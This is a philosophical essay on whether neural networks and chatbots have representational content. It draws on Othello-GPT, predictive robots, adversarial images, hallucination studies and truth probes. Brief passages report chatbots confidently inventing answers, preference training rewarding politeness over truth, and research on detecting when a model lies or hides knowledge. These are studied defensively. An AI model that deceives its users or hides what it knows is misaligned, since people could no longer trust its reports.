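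Korbak needs only the point about learning, which was already plausible when he wrote. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) traces it to Jeffrey Elman, who showed in 1990 that word prediction could give rise to linguistic structure and categories of meaning. Today's models can do far more than those of 2019, but their abilities don't clearly support Korbak. Companies train chatbots on human feedback and other rewards as well as on prediction. Even a model trained only to predict text learns from writing in which people made true and false claims, so Hutto and Myin could trace any content it has back to those people.

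Smaller networks that learned from something other than language provide better evidence. Othello-GPT was trained only on lists of random legal moves, which nobody had made to communicate anything. It had access only to its own inputs, just as the brain does in Hutto's argument. It still learned to track the board and to use this tracking to predict moves. Similarly, the networks that Shai and colleagues studied came to mirror the probabilities of hidden states they could never observe. These results refute the idea that a system with access only to its inputs can learn nothing about the structure that produces them.

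The signalling game is also a useful model of what happens inside the newer networks. An early layer responds to a plural subject, a later layer raises the probability of a plural verb, and training strengthens both when the prediction succeeds. The direction that connects them starts out with no special link to plurals, just as the red card starts out with no special link to rain. But Hutto and Myin's description of the card applies to the direction too. The newer networks therefore greatly strengthen Korbak's case that prediction can produce structure a system uses, but give much less support to his claim that the structure has content.

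### A robot that expects a full battery

Facchin denies that generative models are representations even by the standards of philosophers who say they are. Gładziejewski thinks they mirror the world because he treats each one as a graph, with a node for each variable and lines for the relations among them. In *Are generative models structural representations?*, Facchin objects that a graph is a mathematical object, whereas the vehicle of a representation has to be a physical thing that can affect what the system does. In neural networks, the best candidates are the weights, but each weight helps with many different things, so the weights don't correspond one-to-one with parts of the world the way dots on a map do.

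Facchin argues against looking for the correspondence in a network's activations instead. He says that the space of all possible activations is what resembles the world, but this space is abstract, and only one activation occurs at a time. He adds that the weights must belong to the representation, since changing them makes the network more accurate.

Neither reply seems decisive. A single activation of Othello-GPT contains readable states for all 64 squares, so it is at least a physical candidate for a map of the board. Training can also make the activations more accurate without making the weights part of what is accurate, just as training a surveyor leads to better maps without making the surveyor part of the map.

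In *Predictive processing and anti-representationalism*, Facchin examines a robot controller that Simon Bovet designed. It has a separate network for each sense and for the motors. Each network subtracts the predicted state from the actual one and sends the difference to the others. One robot imitated a female cricket approaching a male's song, with a light in place of the sound. During training, its battery level rose whenever it reached the light. Bovet then raised the battery level the network predicted, and the robot headed for the light.

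The robot also had a reflex to turn back when the scene shifted across its camera. When Bovet added noise to the motors and cut the connection between the motor and visual networks, the robot often zigzagged and failed to arrive. With the connection intact, the robot predicted how its own turns would shift the scene, so those shifts did not trigger the reflex, and it reached the light smoothly.

Facchin concludes that nothing in this controller represents the light. Bovet designed its patterns of activity to match the states of sensors and motors, such as the brightness of a pixel. So if a useful structural likeness fixes their content, they represent those states, not anything in the room. The connections don't represent the light either, because each serves several purposes. A similar robot learned to take the correct turn in a maze, which Facchin counts as a representation-hungry task,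 by predicting how the scene would shift after a touch signal.

Facchin admits he hasn't proved that this verdict holds for every predictive system. The verdict relies heavily on Bovet's stated intentions and on the assumption that learning gave the robot's states no functions of their own. The controller learned by strengthening connections between neurons that were active together, which he says isn't selection. Philosophers who think gradient descent can create functions could accept his verdict on the robot but reject it for networks trained that way.

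Facchin's more general point is harder to answer. Theorists describe the brain's task as minimising prediction error, which concerns only its own signals. Critics ask why an animal with that task doesn't stay in a dark room, where its input would be easy to predict. The standard reply is that the animal's model predicts other sensations, like those of being fed, so the dark room would produce errors. Facchin notes that this reply still mentions only inputs. If theorists said the brain's task was to find food or mates, they could directly explain why animals leave dark rooms, and would have a better reason to say that the brain's states are about those things. But then content would no longer come from prediction alone.

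### Clark's truce

Clark (2015), in *Predicting Peace*, suggests a truce between enactivists and representationalists. He agrees with enactivists that the inner states involved prepare an animal for action rather than build a neutral picture of the world, and that they reflect the animal's history and needs and are only as detailed as the task requires. But he still calls them internal representations. Each level learns a compressed way to predict the one below, and higher levels come to track things like weather fronts, elections and soccer games. He doesn't see how to explain this without mentioning a model. Daniel Williams (2017), in *Predictive Processing and the Representation Wars*, defends and develops the proposal.

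These terms suit enactivists who object mainly to detailed inner pictures, and Brooks could probably accept them too. They don't settle the dispute with Hutto and Myin, who deny content both to states that supposedly describe a scene and to states that prepare a grasp. According to *Moderate Predictive Processing*, the two camps disagree about the contents of generative models but not about what those models do, and the theory lacks constraints strong enough to decide between them.

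Clark's remark about explanation is his best reason for keeping the word "representation". The cyclist example is simple enough to describe as a few numbers adjusting to one another, but with hundreds of levels, nobody could follow such a description without knowing what each level tracks. Hutto and Myin can let neuroscientists say that a level tracks soccer games, as long as "tracks" means that its activity covaries with soccer games and helps the animal deal with them. Both sides could then use the same labels in the laboratory while disagreeing about whether a level that responds to a rugby match has made a mistake.

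## Error, misrepresentation and hallucination

If a brain area that usually responds to soccer responds to a rugby match, the response is an error only if something determines what the area's activity is supposed to track. Most philosophers, including Harding, treat the capacity for error as a test of whether a state has content, because a state that meant whatever caused it would always be right.

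Neural networks make many errors, but "error" can mean several things. Suppose a satnav sends a driver towards a bridge that closed last week.

- **False output:** the satnav announces that the bridge is open.
- **Failed task:** the driver doesn't reach the other side.
- **Factual mismatch:** the satnav's stored map shows an open bridge.
- **Malfunction:** a part of the satnav doesn't do its job, such as a memory chip that corrupts the map.

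Error and malfunction can occur separately. If a bridge closes and nobody sends a satnav the update, its map is wrong even though every part works. If a faulty chip changes the bridge's record to "closed" on the day the bridge happens to close, the chip has malfunctioned but the map is right.

We can call the satnav's map wrong because engineers decided what it was a map of. Nobody decided this for a trained network's activations, so we need a reason to think an activation is about certain facts before we can say it misrepresents them. Radical enactivists can accept that a network's sentences are false by the standards of public language, that it fails tasks and that its parts malfunction, but they deny that any of its activations is false.

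### A network that nearly follows an algorithm

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes how a network's activations might come to be wrong. Its example is a task that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. The child sees two pairs of things, such as two shapes and two faces, and has to say whether the relation within the first pair is the same as within the second. The correct answer for two diamonds and two smiles is "yes", because both pairs match. It is also "yes" for a diamond and a circle followed by a smile and a frown, because neither pair matches.

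A simple algorithm does this by recording whether the shapes match and whether the faces match, then answering "yes" if the two records agree. In earlier work, Geiger and others found this algorithm in a trained network. They couldn't find it by sorting neurons into groups, but they found it after rotating the activation space, which amounts to looking along new directions instead of at individual neurons.

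Now suppose a network follows the algorithm except when it sees a smile and a smirk:

| Input | Correct answer | Network's state for the faces | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two diamonds, two smiles | yes | the usual state for a match | yes |
| Two diamonds, a smile and a frown | no | the usual state for a difference | no |
| Two diamonds, a smile and a smirk | no | the usual state for a match | yes |

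Geiger and colleagues find it natural to say that the network misrepresents the smile and the smirk as matching, and that this helps explain its wrong answer. But a rival algorithm differs only in that it also records a match for a smile and a smirk. The rival fits the network perfectly, and under it no state in the network is wrong. By their own definition, the network strictly speaking implements the rival. So the network misrepresents the faces only if we have a reason to prefer the algorithm that fits slightly worse. The same problem arose with the frog, since taking its state to represent "small dark moving thing" made every snap correct.

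Geiger and colleagues suggest two reasons. A larger system that contains the network might treat the wrong answer as an error and tend to correct it, pulling the network towards the simple algorithm. The simple algorithm might also predict more. If a child who learned the task with faces also succeeds with arrows that point up or down, that supports the idea that she was recording sameness in general. If she fails, her inner state represented at best the sameness of some things. They cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who found that locating such variables in a language model helped to predict how it would handle new versions of a task.

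Predictive success can also count against attributing misrepresentation to a network. Suppose the network matches any two faces with similar mouths. An algorithm that compares mouths would then be just as simple and would predict the network's future outputs better. If the network runs that algorithm, its state correctly represented the smile and the smirk as having similar mouths. An isolated failure is therefore better evidence of misrepresentation than a failure that follows a pattern.

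Geiger and colleagues also say that a good explanation depends on its users' goals and limits. If that is why we prefer the simple algorithm, Egan can reply that the standard of correctness comes from us. A tendency towards correction would provide a standard that depends less on us, but a network's weights usually stay fixed after training, so something would have to correct its states while it runs.

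### A panda that becomes a gibbon

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered, often too slightly for people to notice, to make a network misclassify it. In a famous example from 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda, and an image model then classified it as a gibbon with over 99% confidence. Their method works like gradient descent in reverse. It leaves the weights alone and changes each pixel slightly in whichever direction raises the loss:

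x′ = x + ε · sign(∂L/∂x)

Here x is the original picture, L is the loss, ∂L/∂x is the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel, and ε is the small amount by which each pixel's value changes.

The label "gibbon" is false, and the network has failed its task. Suppose researchers also found that a direction inside the network was active, and that this direction is normally active when the input shows a gibbon. Someone might conclude that the network represents a gibbon where there is none and that the direction has malfunctioned.

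A 2019 experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues makes this less clear. They altered pictures so that a network misclassified them, gave each picture the wrong label the network had chosen, and trained a new network on the result. Nearly all the labels in this training set looked wrong to a person, but the new network did well on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures. The faint patterns in the altered pictures must therefore covary with the labels in ordinary photographs too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite this work as evidence that networks often rely on concepts that aren't obvious to people.

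If the direction for gibbons responds to such patterns, it may be doing what training selected it to do. Its response is then an error only if the direction means "gibbon" rather than "pattern common in photographs of gibbons". As with the faces, the more regular the network's mistakes are, the easier it is to find a description on which its internal state is correct.

### Birthdays that nobody mentioned

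A language model hallucinates when it produces a plausible falsehood. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, because his birthday is in the autumn.

They explain such errors by comparing writing true statements with recognising them. Take a set of plausible statements, of which V are valid and E are errors. A language model can serve as a classifier if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/E. Now test this classifier on a mixture, half of it valid statements and half errors chosen at random. Kalai and colleagues prove that

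rate of false outputs ≥ 2 × (rate of misclassification) − V/E − δ

The last term, δ, measures the model's miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model assigns to the statements above the cut-off and their total probability in the kind of text it is trained to imitate.

Suppose a model was not trained on a certain person's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. One date is valid and the other 364 are errors. Each date gets a probability of 1/365, which is below the cut-off of 1/364, so the classifier labels them all as errors. It is wrong only about the valid date, which makes up half the test, so its misclassification rate is 0.5. No date passes the cut-off, so δ is zero. The formula then gives a minimum error rate for the model of 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also about 99.7%.

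A model could avoid all such errors by always writing "I don't know", but people rarely write that, so δ would be large. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which are trained just to imitate text. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. By contrast, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that large models rarely misspell words or leave brackets unclosed, because spelling and brackets follow patterns.

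Later training could teach a model to abstain, but most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores higher by guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) describes an experiment in which models answered each of 4,326 factual questions twice and abstained if the answers disagreed. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14%. Its right answers also fell, from 49% to 42%, so a test that counted only right answers would have ranked the more reliable version lower.

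On this account, a false output doesn't require a false internal state. A base model that gives every date the same probability is as uncertain as it ought to be. It writes "3 July" because the program running it has to select something. The sentence is false, but nothing in the model represents the birthday as 3 July, and no part has malfunctioned. DeepSeek-V3 had received further training, but its three different answers suggest that it hadn't stored a wrong date either.

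### Names that a model recognises

The statistical account doesn't explain every hallucination. Kalai and Vempala (2023) pointed out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that it gives no reason for models to invent references to books and articles, since real ones tend to appear more than once in the training data.

Researchers at Anthropic found a mechanism behind one such invention in 2025. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, and it replied with an apology that it couldn't find a record of him. Features that promote this kind of reply seem to be active by default whenever the model answers a user. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for familiar names and known answers suppress these default features, and the model outputs "Basketball". When the researchers amplified the known-answer features while the model processed the question about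 Batkin, it named a seemingly random sport.

They also asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper that he didn't write. Some of the features for familiar names and known answers were weakly active. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had already found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if a model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. One feature was active on names like "LeBron James" and *12 Angry Men*, and another was active on the invented player "Wilson Brown" and the invented film *20 Angry Men*.

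They then changed these features while the smaller model answered 100 questions about unknown names. Amplifying the unknown-name feature made the model refuse almost every time. Amplifying the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown. Refusals fell sharply when they altered the weights so that no part of the model could write to the unknown-name direction. The unknown-name feature also seems to affect recall, because amplifying it made later parts of the model draw less on the name when looking up facts.

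Ferrando and colleagues intervened by adding vectors about twice as long as the activations, so Grant and colleagues' worry about unnatural states applies. The effects were weaker in larger models. In Anthropic's study, activating the features for unknown names wasn't enough to make Claude refuse the question about Michael Jordan. The features are clearly part of the mechanism, but probably not all of it.

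The invented paper is a better candidate for misrepresentation than the invented birthday, because a particular internal state helped to cause it. Whether that state is wrong depends on what its features mean. If they mean "I can answer this", they are wrong about what the model can do. If they mean "this name is familiar", they are correct, and the error occurs in later layers, which treat familiarity as knowledge.

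| | Panda classified as a gibbon | Invented birthday | Invented paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| False output | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Failed task | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Factual mismatch | If the state means "gibbon" | Probably not | If the features mean "I can answer this" |
| Malfunction | Doubtful | Not in a base model | Depends on what training selected the features to do |

An internal state can also be more accurate than the output. Ferrando and colleagues studied a chat version of an earlier Gemma model and found a feature that helps predict errors. When a wrong answer was compared with a right one, the feature was more active before the wrong one about 73% of the time. Researchers who build deception probes hope to exploit such gaps between a model's output and what its activations indicate.

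### Is there anything to misrepresent?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the idea that a hallucinating model has got something wrong internally. They write that transformers "do not model the world; they model text." A model continues patterns, and where the patterns are sparse it fills the gap with text that fits. It can't detect that it lacks a fact, because for a transformer "I do not know" has "no internal correlate".

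The evidence is against Ackermann and Emanuilov's claim that abstaining is only a phrase that models learn to produce in certain contexts. The unknown-name feature is active across players, films, cities and songs, and it controls refusals. Ferrando and colleagues found it in the base model, before the training that teaches a chatbot to refuse. In the 2026 experiment, models also abstained more often when their instructions gave more credit for abstaining. But when the scoring was equivalent to deducting three or nine points for a wrong answer, all four models would have scored higher by never answering.

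Ackermann and Emanuilov could reply that the feature tracks only how rare a name is in text. That may be true, and it would explain why the model was overconfident about Karpathy. But the feature would still be an internal correlate of not knowing, though an unreliable one.

Othello-GPT counts against the claim that transformers model only text, because its activations track a board that its training data never describes. Even if language models modeled only text, they could still get facts about text wrong. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered "2" or "3". A related model that reasons step by step spelled the word out and correctly counted one. If DeepSeek-V3 has an internal state for the number of Ds, that state could fail to match the word in the prompt even if the model had no connection to the world beyond the text.

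Ackermann and Emanuilov also tested what they call a Licensing Oracle, a program that checks a model's answers against a database and blocks any it can't confirm. No false answers got through on questions about American rivers or about philosophers. This is a good way to stop false outputs, but the result is little evidence about the model's internal states, because the program would block false answers whatever those states were.

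Radical enactivists could still insist that no state of a transformer amounts to knowledge or ignorance, because none of its states refers to anything. That is a claim about content, and they would need a philosophical argument for it, such as the hard problem of content.

### The wrong key

If a system detects and corrects its own errors, it may seem that it must represent things correctly or incorrectly. Lee (2018) argued similarly that when a system adjusts its behaviour because an inner structure doesn't match its task, we have reason to credit the structure with accuracy conditions.

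Segundo-Ortin and Hutto reply with their example of a device that tries one key after another until a lock turns. A key that doesn't fit isn't false, and no part of the device represents the key as fitting. The same applies to the procedure that reduced GPT-5's errors. It responds to a mismatch between two answers without comparing either with the facts, and two matching answers can both be false.

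A device that tries one key after another shows that error correction does not require representational content. However, the device treats every wrong key alike, because resistance only makes it try another. By contrast, after researchers edited Othello-GPT's internal board, its predictions were wrong for the real game but right for the altered one.

Segundo-Ortin and Hutto could point out that a wrong key may be right for some other lock, but its only effect there is to open that lock. A state that misrepresents something should have many different effects, depending on what else the system is doing, and all of them should be appropriate to the same circumstances, which do not actually hold.

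An invented birthday would be a good test of whether a false internal state causes a hallucination. Suppose a model says that someone born on 3 October was born on 3 July. Researchers could ask again in a fresh conversation, then ask for the person's star sign and whether their birthday falls before August. If a single internal state is responsible, the model should repeat the date, answer "Cancer" and say that the birthday falls before August. Shifting that state towards October, while keeping the activations within their natural range, should correct all three answers without changing the model's answers about other people's birthdays. If the answers are inconsistent, as DeepSeek-V3's dates were, the model is more likely to be guessing, with no false state behind its answers.

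The researchers would also have to rule out rival descriptions, as with the smile and the smirk. If the model gave 3 July for everyone with a similar name, the state might correctly track what is typical of such names. Telling the model the true date later in the conversation would help. If the same state then changed, and the model's other answers changed with it, the model would be correcting the source of its errors, whereas the device with the keys only moves on to the next key.

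A result like this would be hard to describe as just misfit, because researchers would need to mention the wrong date to predict the wrong star sign. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto could still say that the state merely corresponds to 3 July, but they would then agree with their opponents about which state caused the error and how to repair it.

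## Can training on language give a model content?

When DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, each answer was false by the standards of English. But the model may not have *claimed* anything, since a printing error can also put a false sentence on a page without anyone claiming it. Radical enactivists can say that a frog or an Othello network has nothing to do with making claims, but this is harder to say of a chatbot, which learned from an enormous amount of public language and uses that language to answer people.

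Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, notes that early attempts to show that chatbots use words meaningfully relied on theories of mental content. But Hutto and Myin hold that mental content depends on taking part in a public practice, so they would first have to ask whether a model takes part in one.

### What making a claim requires

Their account of claim-making sets roughly three conditions:

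- **Public norms:** speakers share symbols, and some uses of those symbols count as mistakes.
- **Correction:** speakers can respond to a challenge by defending what they said or taking it back.
- **Independence:** speakers treat things as being a certain way "independently of what might be said about them", in words that Thompson quotes from the 2017 book.

Hutto and Myin, borrowing a phrase from the philosopher Huw Price, say that language users bind themselves "to standards beyond themselves". Villagers, for example, understand that a bridge may be closed even if everyone in the village says it is open. The players in Korbak's signalling game shared a code, but neither could dispute the message on a card.

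Radical enactivists use these conditions to deny content to animal signals. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and *From Deed to Word* counts these calls as symbols. It also argues that small male crickets misrepresent themselves when they imitate the calls of larger males. Radical enactivists reply that a call can be specific to snakes without representing that there is a snake. If a monkey gives the snake call at a garden hose, the others may waste some effort, but no monkey asks whether the call was true.

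That reply doesn't work for chatbots. If a user asks a chatbot whether its last answer was true or what it meant by a word, it will often give a sensible reply or withdraw the answer. Radical enactivists must either accept that the chatbot makes claims or explain why these exchanges don't show that it does. They could compare the chatbot to a toddler who copies a chess player's movements exactly but hasn't checkmated anyone, because the toddler isn't playing chess.

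### From predicting text to checking a calendar

The people who wrote a model's training text followed norms, but pretraining doesn't hold the model to those norms. If a text calls apples rainbow-coloured, the loss is lower when the model gives "rainbow" a higher probability. The text also contains corrections, such as a forum reply that points out a mistake, but the model is trained to predict the mistake and the reply in the same way.

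In preference training, people judge the model's own answers for the first time. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa, 2024) argues that these judgements give a chatbot's words a standard of correctness. It draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that a sentence gets its meaning from its role in reasoning. For example, someone who says an apple is red is committed to its being coloured and can't also say it is green. Speakers keep track of one another's commitments and penalise those who break them. Arai and Tsugawa regard an evaluator's low rating as a penalty of this kind.

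The formula for training the second model, which scores the chatbot's answers, shows what the penalty depends on. For each pair of answers, the loss is

−ln σ(r_w − r_l)

Here r_w is the score for the answer the evaluator preferred, r_l is the score for the other answer, and σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose "Apples are red" scores 2 and "Apples are rainbow-coloured" scores 1. If the evaluator preferred "red", the loss is −ln σ(1), or about 0.31. If the evaluator preferred "rainbow-coloured", it is −ln σ(−1), or about 1.31. In both cases, training raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's. Nothing in the formula refers to apples, so their real colour affects training only if it influenced the evaluator.

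Arai and Tsugawa accept this consequence. If someone replaced every "Apples are red" in the training text with "Apples are rainbow-coloured", they expect the model would come to agree that apples are rainbow-coloured. They conclude that truth for a chatbot is a matter of consensus between the model and the people it deals with. This conflicts with the independence condition, because Hutto and Myin think everyone can agree and still be wrong. *The Polite Liar* (2025) also criticises preference training for rewarding politeness over truth. Its example is a chatbot that says a meeting is at 3 pm without access to a calendar.

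But a child who had never seen an apple and had only heard that apples were rainbow-coloured would say so too. She would still be making a false claim about apples. If she then saw one, she could conclude that everyone had been wrong. So the independence condition concerns what speakers do when the facts turn out to differ from what people say, and can't require them to check every fact for themselves.

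Tools make it possible to test a model for this. Suppose a chatbot with access to a calendar answers that a meeting is at 3 pm, and the user insists that it is at 4. If the chatbot changes its answer whenever a user insists, it treats the time as something people can settle by talking. If it keeps answering 3 because of the calendar entry, and changes its answer when the entry changes, it comes closer to meeting the condition. But a person wrote the calendar entry, so a thermometer would be a better test. The chatbot should rely on the thermometer over the user, unless there were good signs that the thermometer was broken.

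A model can usually take account of a correction for the rest of a conversation, but its weights don't change, so it may repeat the mistake to the next user. This makes it different from most people, but it doesn't seem to rule out making claims. Someone with severe amnesia can also forget a correction by the next day, and we still think they make claims.

A thermostat responds to the temperature regardless of what anyone says, but it can't discuss whether its reading is right. A chatbot that passed the thermometer test could both respond this way and discuss its reading, so it would behave as all three conditions require, unlike any frog or monkey.

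### Who makes the claim?

One could conclude that such models have joined the practice and that their claims have content. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes a similar view to the philosopher Reto Gubelmann, who thinks preference training involves models in some norm-governed practices, so that their words have meaning. But Gubelmann has also argued that models can't yet perform speech acts, which are things done by speaking, such as promising or asserting. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) contrasts this with work by Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne, which suggests that models may be able to assert things but not perform other speech acts. Assertion alone would be enough for Hutto and Myin, because it is the speech act that can be true or false.

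A model's words might also refer to things without the model asserting anything. *Technohybridism* (2026) cites Mandelkern and Linzen's argument that these words may refer because of the model's place in the community whose text it learned from. In the same way, someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still talk about elms, because other people know the difference. This could explain why "elm" in a chatbot's answer means elms, but not who, if anyone, is making the claim.

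Others think people supply the meaning. Durt, Froese and Fuchs, in *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*, argue that models capture the "statistical contours" of how people use words. They say only part of that use gets into writing, and readers fill in the rest. When they gave GPT-3 a survey question about strange experiences during the Covid pandemic, its answer described feeling more anxious and having intrusive thoughts about the virus. Readers can easily sympathise with the apparent speaker, although no such person exists.

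This explains the survey answer well. It is less convincing when a chatbot finds a spreadsheet mistake that its user missed. The user has to understand the answer, but she didn't supply the information that the total in row 12 was wrong.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues more generally that the norms belong on the human side. He says that only the person receiving an output enforces its correctness, that only people are accountable for it, and that its standing depends entirely on how people take it up. On his view, a speaker can make a commitment only from a position where others can challenge and penalise them. No behaviour can show that a model is in that position, so he thinks it makes no difference that some models can report, unreliably, on their own internal states.

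The claim about enforcement seems too strong. A model can run a program it has written, see an error and fix it before anyone reads the result. Arai and Tsugawa also mention training in which models judge one another's answers without people taking part. Fenoglio could reply that people set up these checks and decided what they were for. His point about accountability is stronger. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a drug, a company or a doctor has to answer for it.

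Still, a chess program can checkmate a grandmaster without being accountable to anyone. People decided to treat its outputs as moves, but the checkmate belongs to the program and not to its programmers, who may be poor players. Unlike the toddler, the program chooses moves that suit the position. If asserting is like checkmating, people could treat a model's outputs as claims, and those claims would be the model's own. If asserting is more like taking out a mortgage, someone has to be liable, and Fenoglio is right about current models. In that case, Hutto and Myin would have to add liability to their conditions, which don't mention it. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an AI system the required standing.

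Many enactivists think language models lack something that conversation presupposes. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) argue that a language model isn't an autonomous agent because it isn't produced or even directly affected by its own activity, doesn't generate its own goals or norms, and only partly originates and sustains its interactions. They call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks", though they accept that people can have genuine conversational experiences with it.

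Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann likewise deny that models in their present form can be linguistic agents as people are. They see language as something people do together, with bodies and with something at stake. Their main example is algospeak, coded vocabulary such as "unalive" for "kill" that people use to get past the software that moderates online platforms. These speakers change the language because they could lose a post or an account. A model can learn "unalive" from their writing, but has nothing of its own to protect by using it.

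These differences are good reasons to deny that models are agents like us, but it is less clear that they stop a model from making a claim. Hutto and Myin argue that the norms of truth lie outside the speaker, so a speaker doesn't have to generate them. A speaker also doesn't need to have much at stake, since a dying man with nothing left to lose can still say something false about where he hid the money.

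Radical enactivists have a further reason to side with Barandiaran and Almendros. In Hutto and Myin's account, the first people to make claims could already direct themselves at things and attend to one another, and a language model never went through that stage. But an account of how people acquired content doesn't show that this is the only way to acquire it. To deny that models can have content, radical enactivists would have to insist that all cognition is the activity of a living thing in its surroundings. That position is consistent and close to what they say elsewhere, but it would mean that a model lacks content because it isn't alive, no matter how well it meets the three conditions on making claims.

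### Claims with content from parts without it

Radical enactivists could accept that a model makes claims without accepting that its internal features have content, since they don't think the parts of a human speaker's brain have content either. A designer who draws the wrong chair when asked what an Eames lounge chair looks like has made a mistake, but she wouldn't have made one by absent-mindedly doodling the same lines. Radical enactivists say that content belongs to the activity in its setting, not to the lines or to anything in her head. Similarly, a model could truthfully claim that the Golden Gate Bridge is in California even if its internal feature for the bridge was neither true nor false.

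This combination is consistent, but there is some reason to doubt it. Raleigh argued that if public practices can give content to a calculator's display, they might also give content to the parts behind it. His point is harder to avoid when a model reasons without writing down its steps. A model asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas might write "Texas" and then "Austin", or only "Austin". Suppose that in the second case researchers find an internal state that tracks Texas, replace it with one that tracks California, and the model answers "Sacramento". The written "Texas" would be part of a claim that could be false. It seems arbitrary to deny this of an unwritten step that plays the same role.

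Radical enactivists can reply by comparing the model with a person. Someone who works out the answer silently also takes Dallas to be in Texas, and might be wrong. On their view, the *person* does this, having learned to make such claims aloud, and no item in the brain does. Radical enactivists could likewise say that the model, rather than its activation, takes Dallas to be in Texas.

That makes the position stable, but the only remaining dispute would be whether the state researchers found and changed was itself about Texas. Radical enactivists would also have to treat Othello-GPT very differently from the language model, because it has never taken part in a conversation. Probes and interventions that work equally well on both networks would help explain a contentful activity in one and a contentless activity in the other. Hutto and Myin could accept this, since they think much depends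 on context. For example, raising an arm can be a vote at a meeting but may only be a stretch at home.

### Do sentences have content?

Matthew Harvey (not the Inman Harvey who questioned Clark about prediction) objected in 2015 that Hutto and Myin reject representations in the head but keep an old-fashioned representational theory of language, in which sentences are public vehicles that express propositions. He argued that their description of how children learn to think with language doesn't need this assumption, and that the assumption brings back a version of the hard problem of content for sounds and marks. *From Deed to Word* similarly says that Hutto and Myin have joined "the representationalist camp", with representations outside the head instead of inside it.

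The view that content belongs to activities partly answers Harvey, because it means a sentence doesn't carry content by itself. But this view doesn't explain what makes an activity true or false. In a comment on Hutto and Myin's blog post, the philosopher Carl Sachs asked whether they understood content as Fodor did or, like Brandom, in terms of social practices. He suggested that Brandom's account would suit enactivism better.

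Brandom's account offers a way to meet the objection. As Arai and Tsugawa explain, calling a statement true expresses a commitment to it and doesn't describe a relation between words and the world. Hutto and Myin could then explain claims by what people do with them, such as challenging, supporting and withdrawing them. In this practice, the independence condition would become the rule that no amount of agreement settles whether apples are red. People follow this rule when they look at an apple to find out its colour. Heras-Escribano proposes a similar repair, using social norms that don't describe anything.

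This reply to Harvey makes it harder to exclude language models, because a model can learn from text to challenge, support and withdraw claims. Wallis (2026), in *Communication, Vocalisation, and Language*, says that language models don't understand language but "do" it by capturing social practices. If content consists in what speakers do with claims, a radical enactivist needs to say what understanding would add. Arai and Tsugawa leave open whether models reason with concepts, as Brandom requires. They also worry that his theory is about whole propositions, while networks work with continuous vectors. This worry matters less to a radical enactivist, who doesn't expect to find propositions inside a speaker.

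Hutto and Myin could instead accept Harvey's objection and give up content in language too. Harvey thinks words seem like abstract forms with definite meanings to literate people, and that anti-representationalists should explain this by how learning a language shapes and stabilises attention. On that view, neither a forester nor a chatbot would have content in Hutto and Myin's sense, and we would have to compare them by what they can do with words. Radical enactivists would no longer need to explain how claims become true or false, but they would lose their distinction between basic cognition and the kind that comes with language.

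## Reading beliefs and goals from a model's internals

If a chatbot says that a 4 pm meeting is at 3 pm, it may be mistaken or lying, and the wording of the answer doesn't show which. Some safety researchers hope to find out by inspecting a model's activations. In 2021, Paul Christiano and colleagues named one version of this project "eliciting latent knowledge". It aims to recover information that a model has but doesn't state. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses censored Chinese language models as real test cases.

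In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) wants a more ambitious version, a "thought logging" system that lists a model's beliefs, goals and degrees of confidence as they change. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. A list of active concepts wouldn't be enough, because it could be the same for a model that believes a war has started and one that wants to start a war.

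### Probes for truth

A truth probe predicts from a model's activations whether a statement is true. Researchers usually train one on statements they have already labelled, but Collin Burns and colleagues found a way to do without labels in 2022. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, explain how it works. The researchers pair each statement with its negation, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". The probe gives the two statements probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, and training reduces

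(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to nearly 1, and the second is small when one of them is near zero. A probe that outputs 0.5 and 0.5 scores 0.25, while one that outputs 0.9 and 0.2 scores 0.05. The formula contains no information about which statement is true. Burns and colleagues hoped that truth would be the easiest to find of the properties that fit this pattern, and their probes were often more than 80% accurate.

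Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA 30b, an early model from Meta, and found accuracy between 50% and 57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score for such a probe. The probe on the last layer gave ordinary statements an average of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035. It had mostly learned to detect the word "not", which satisfies the formula almost perfectly.

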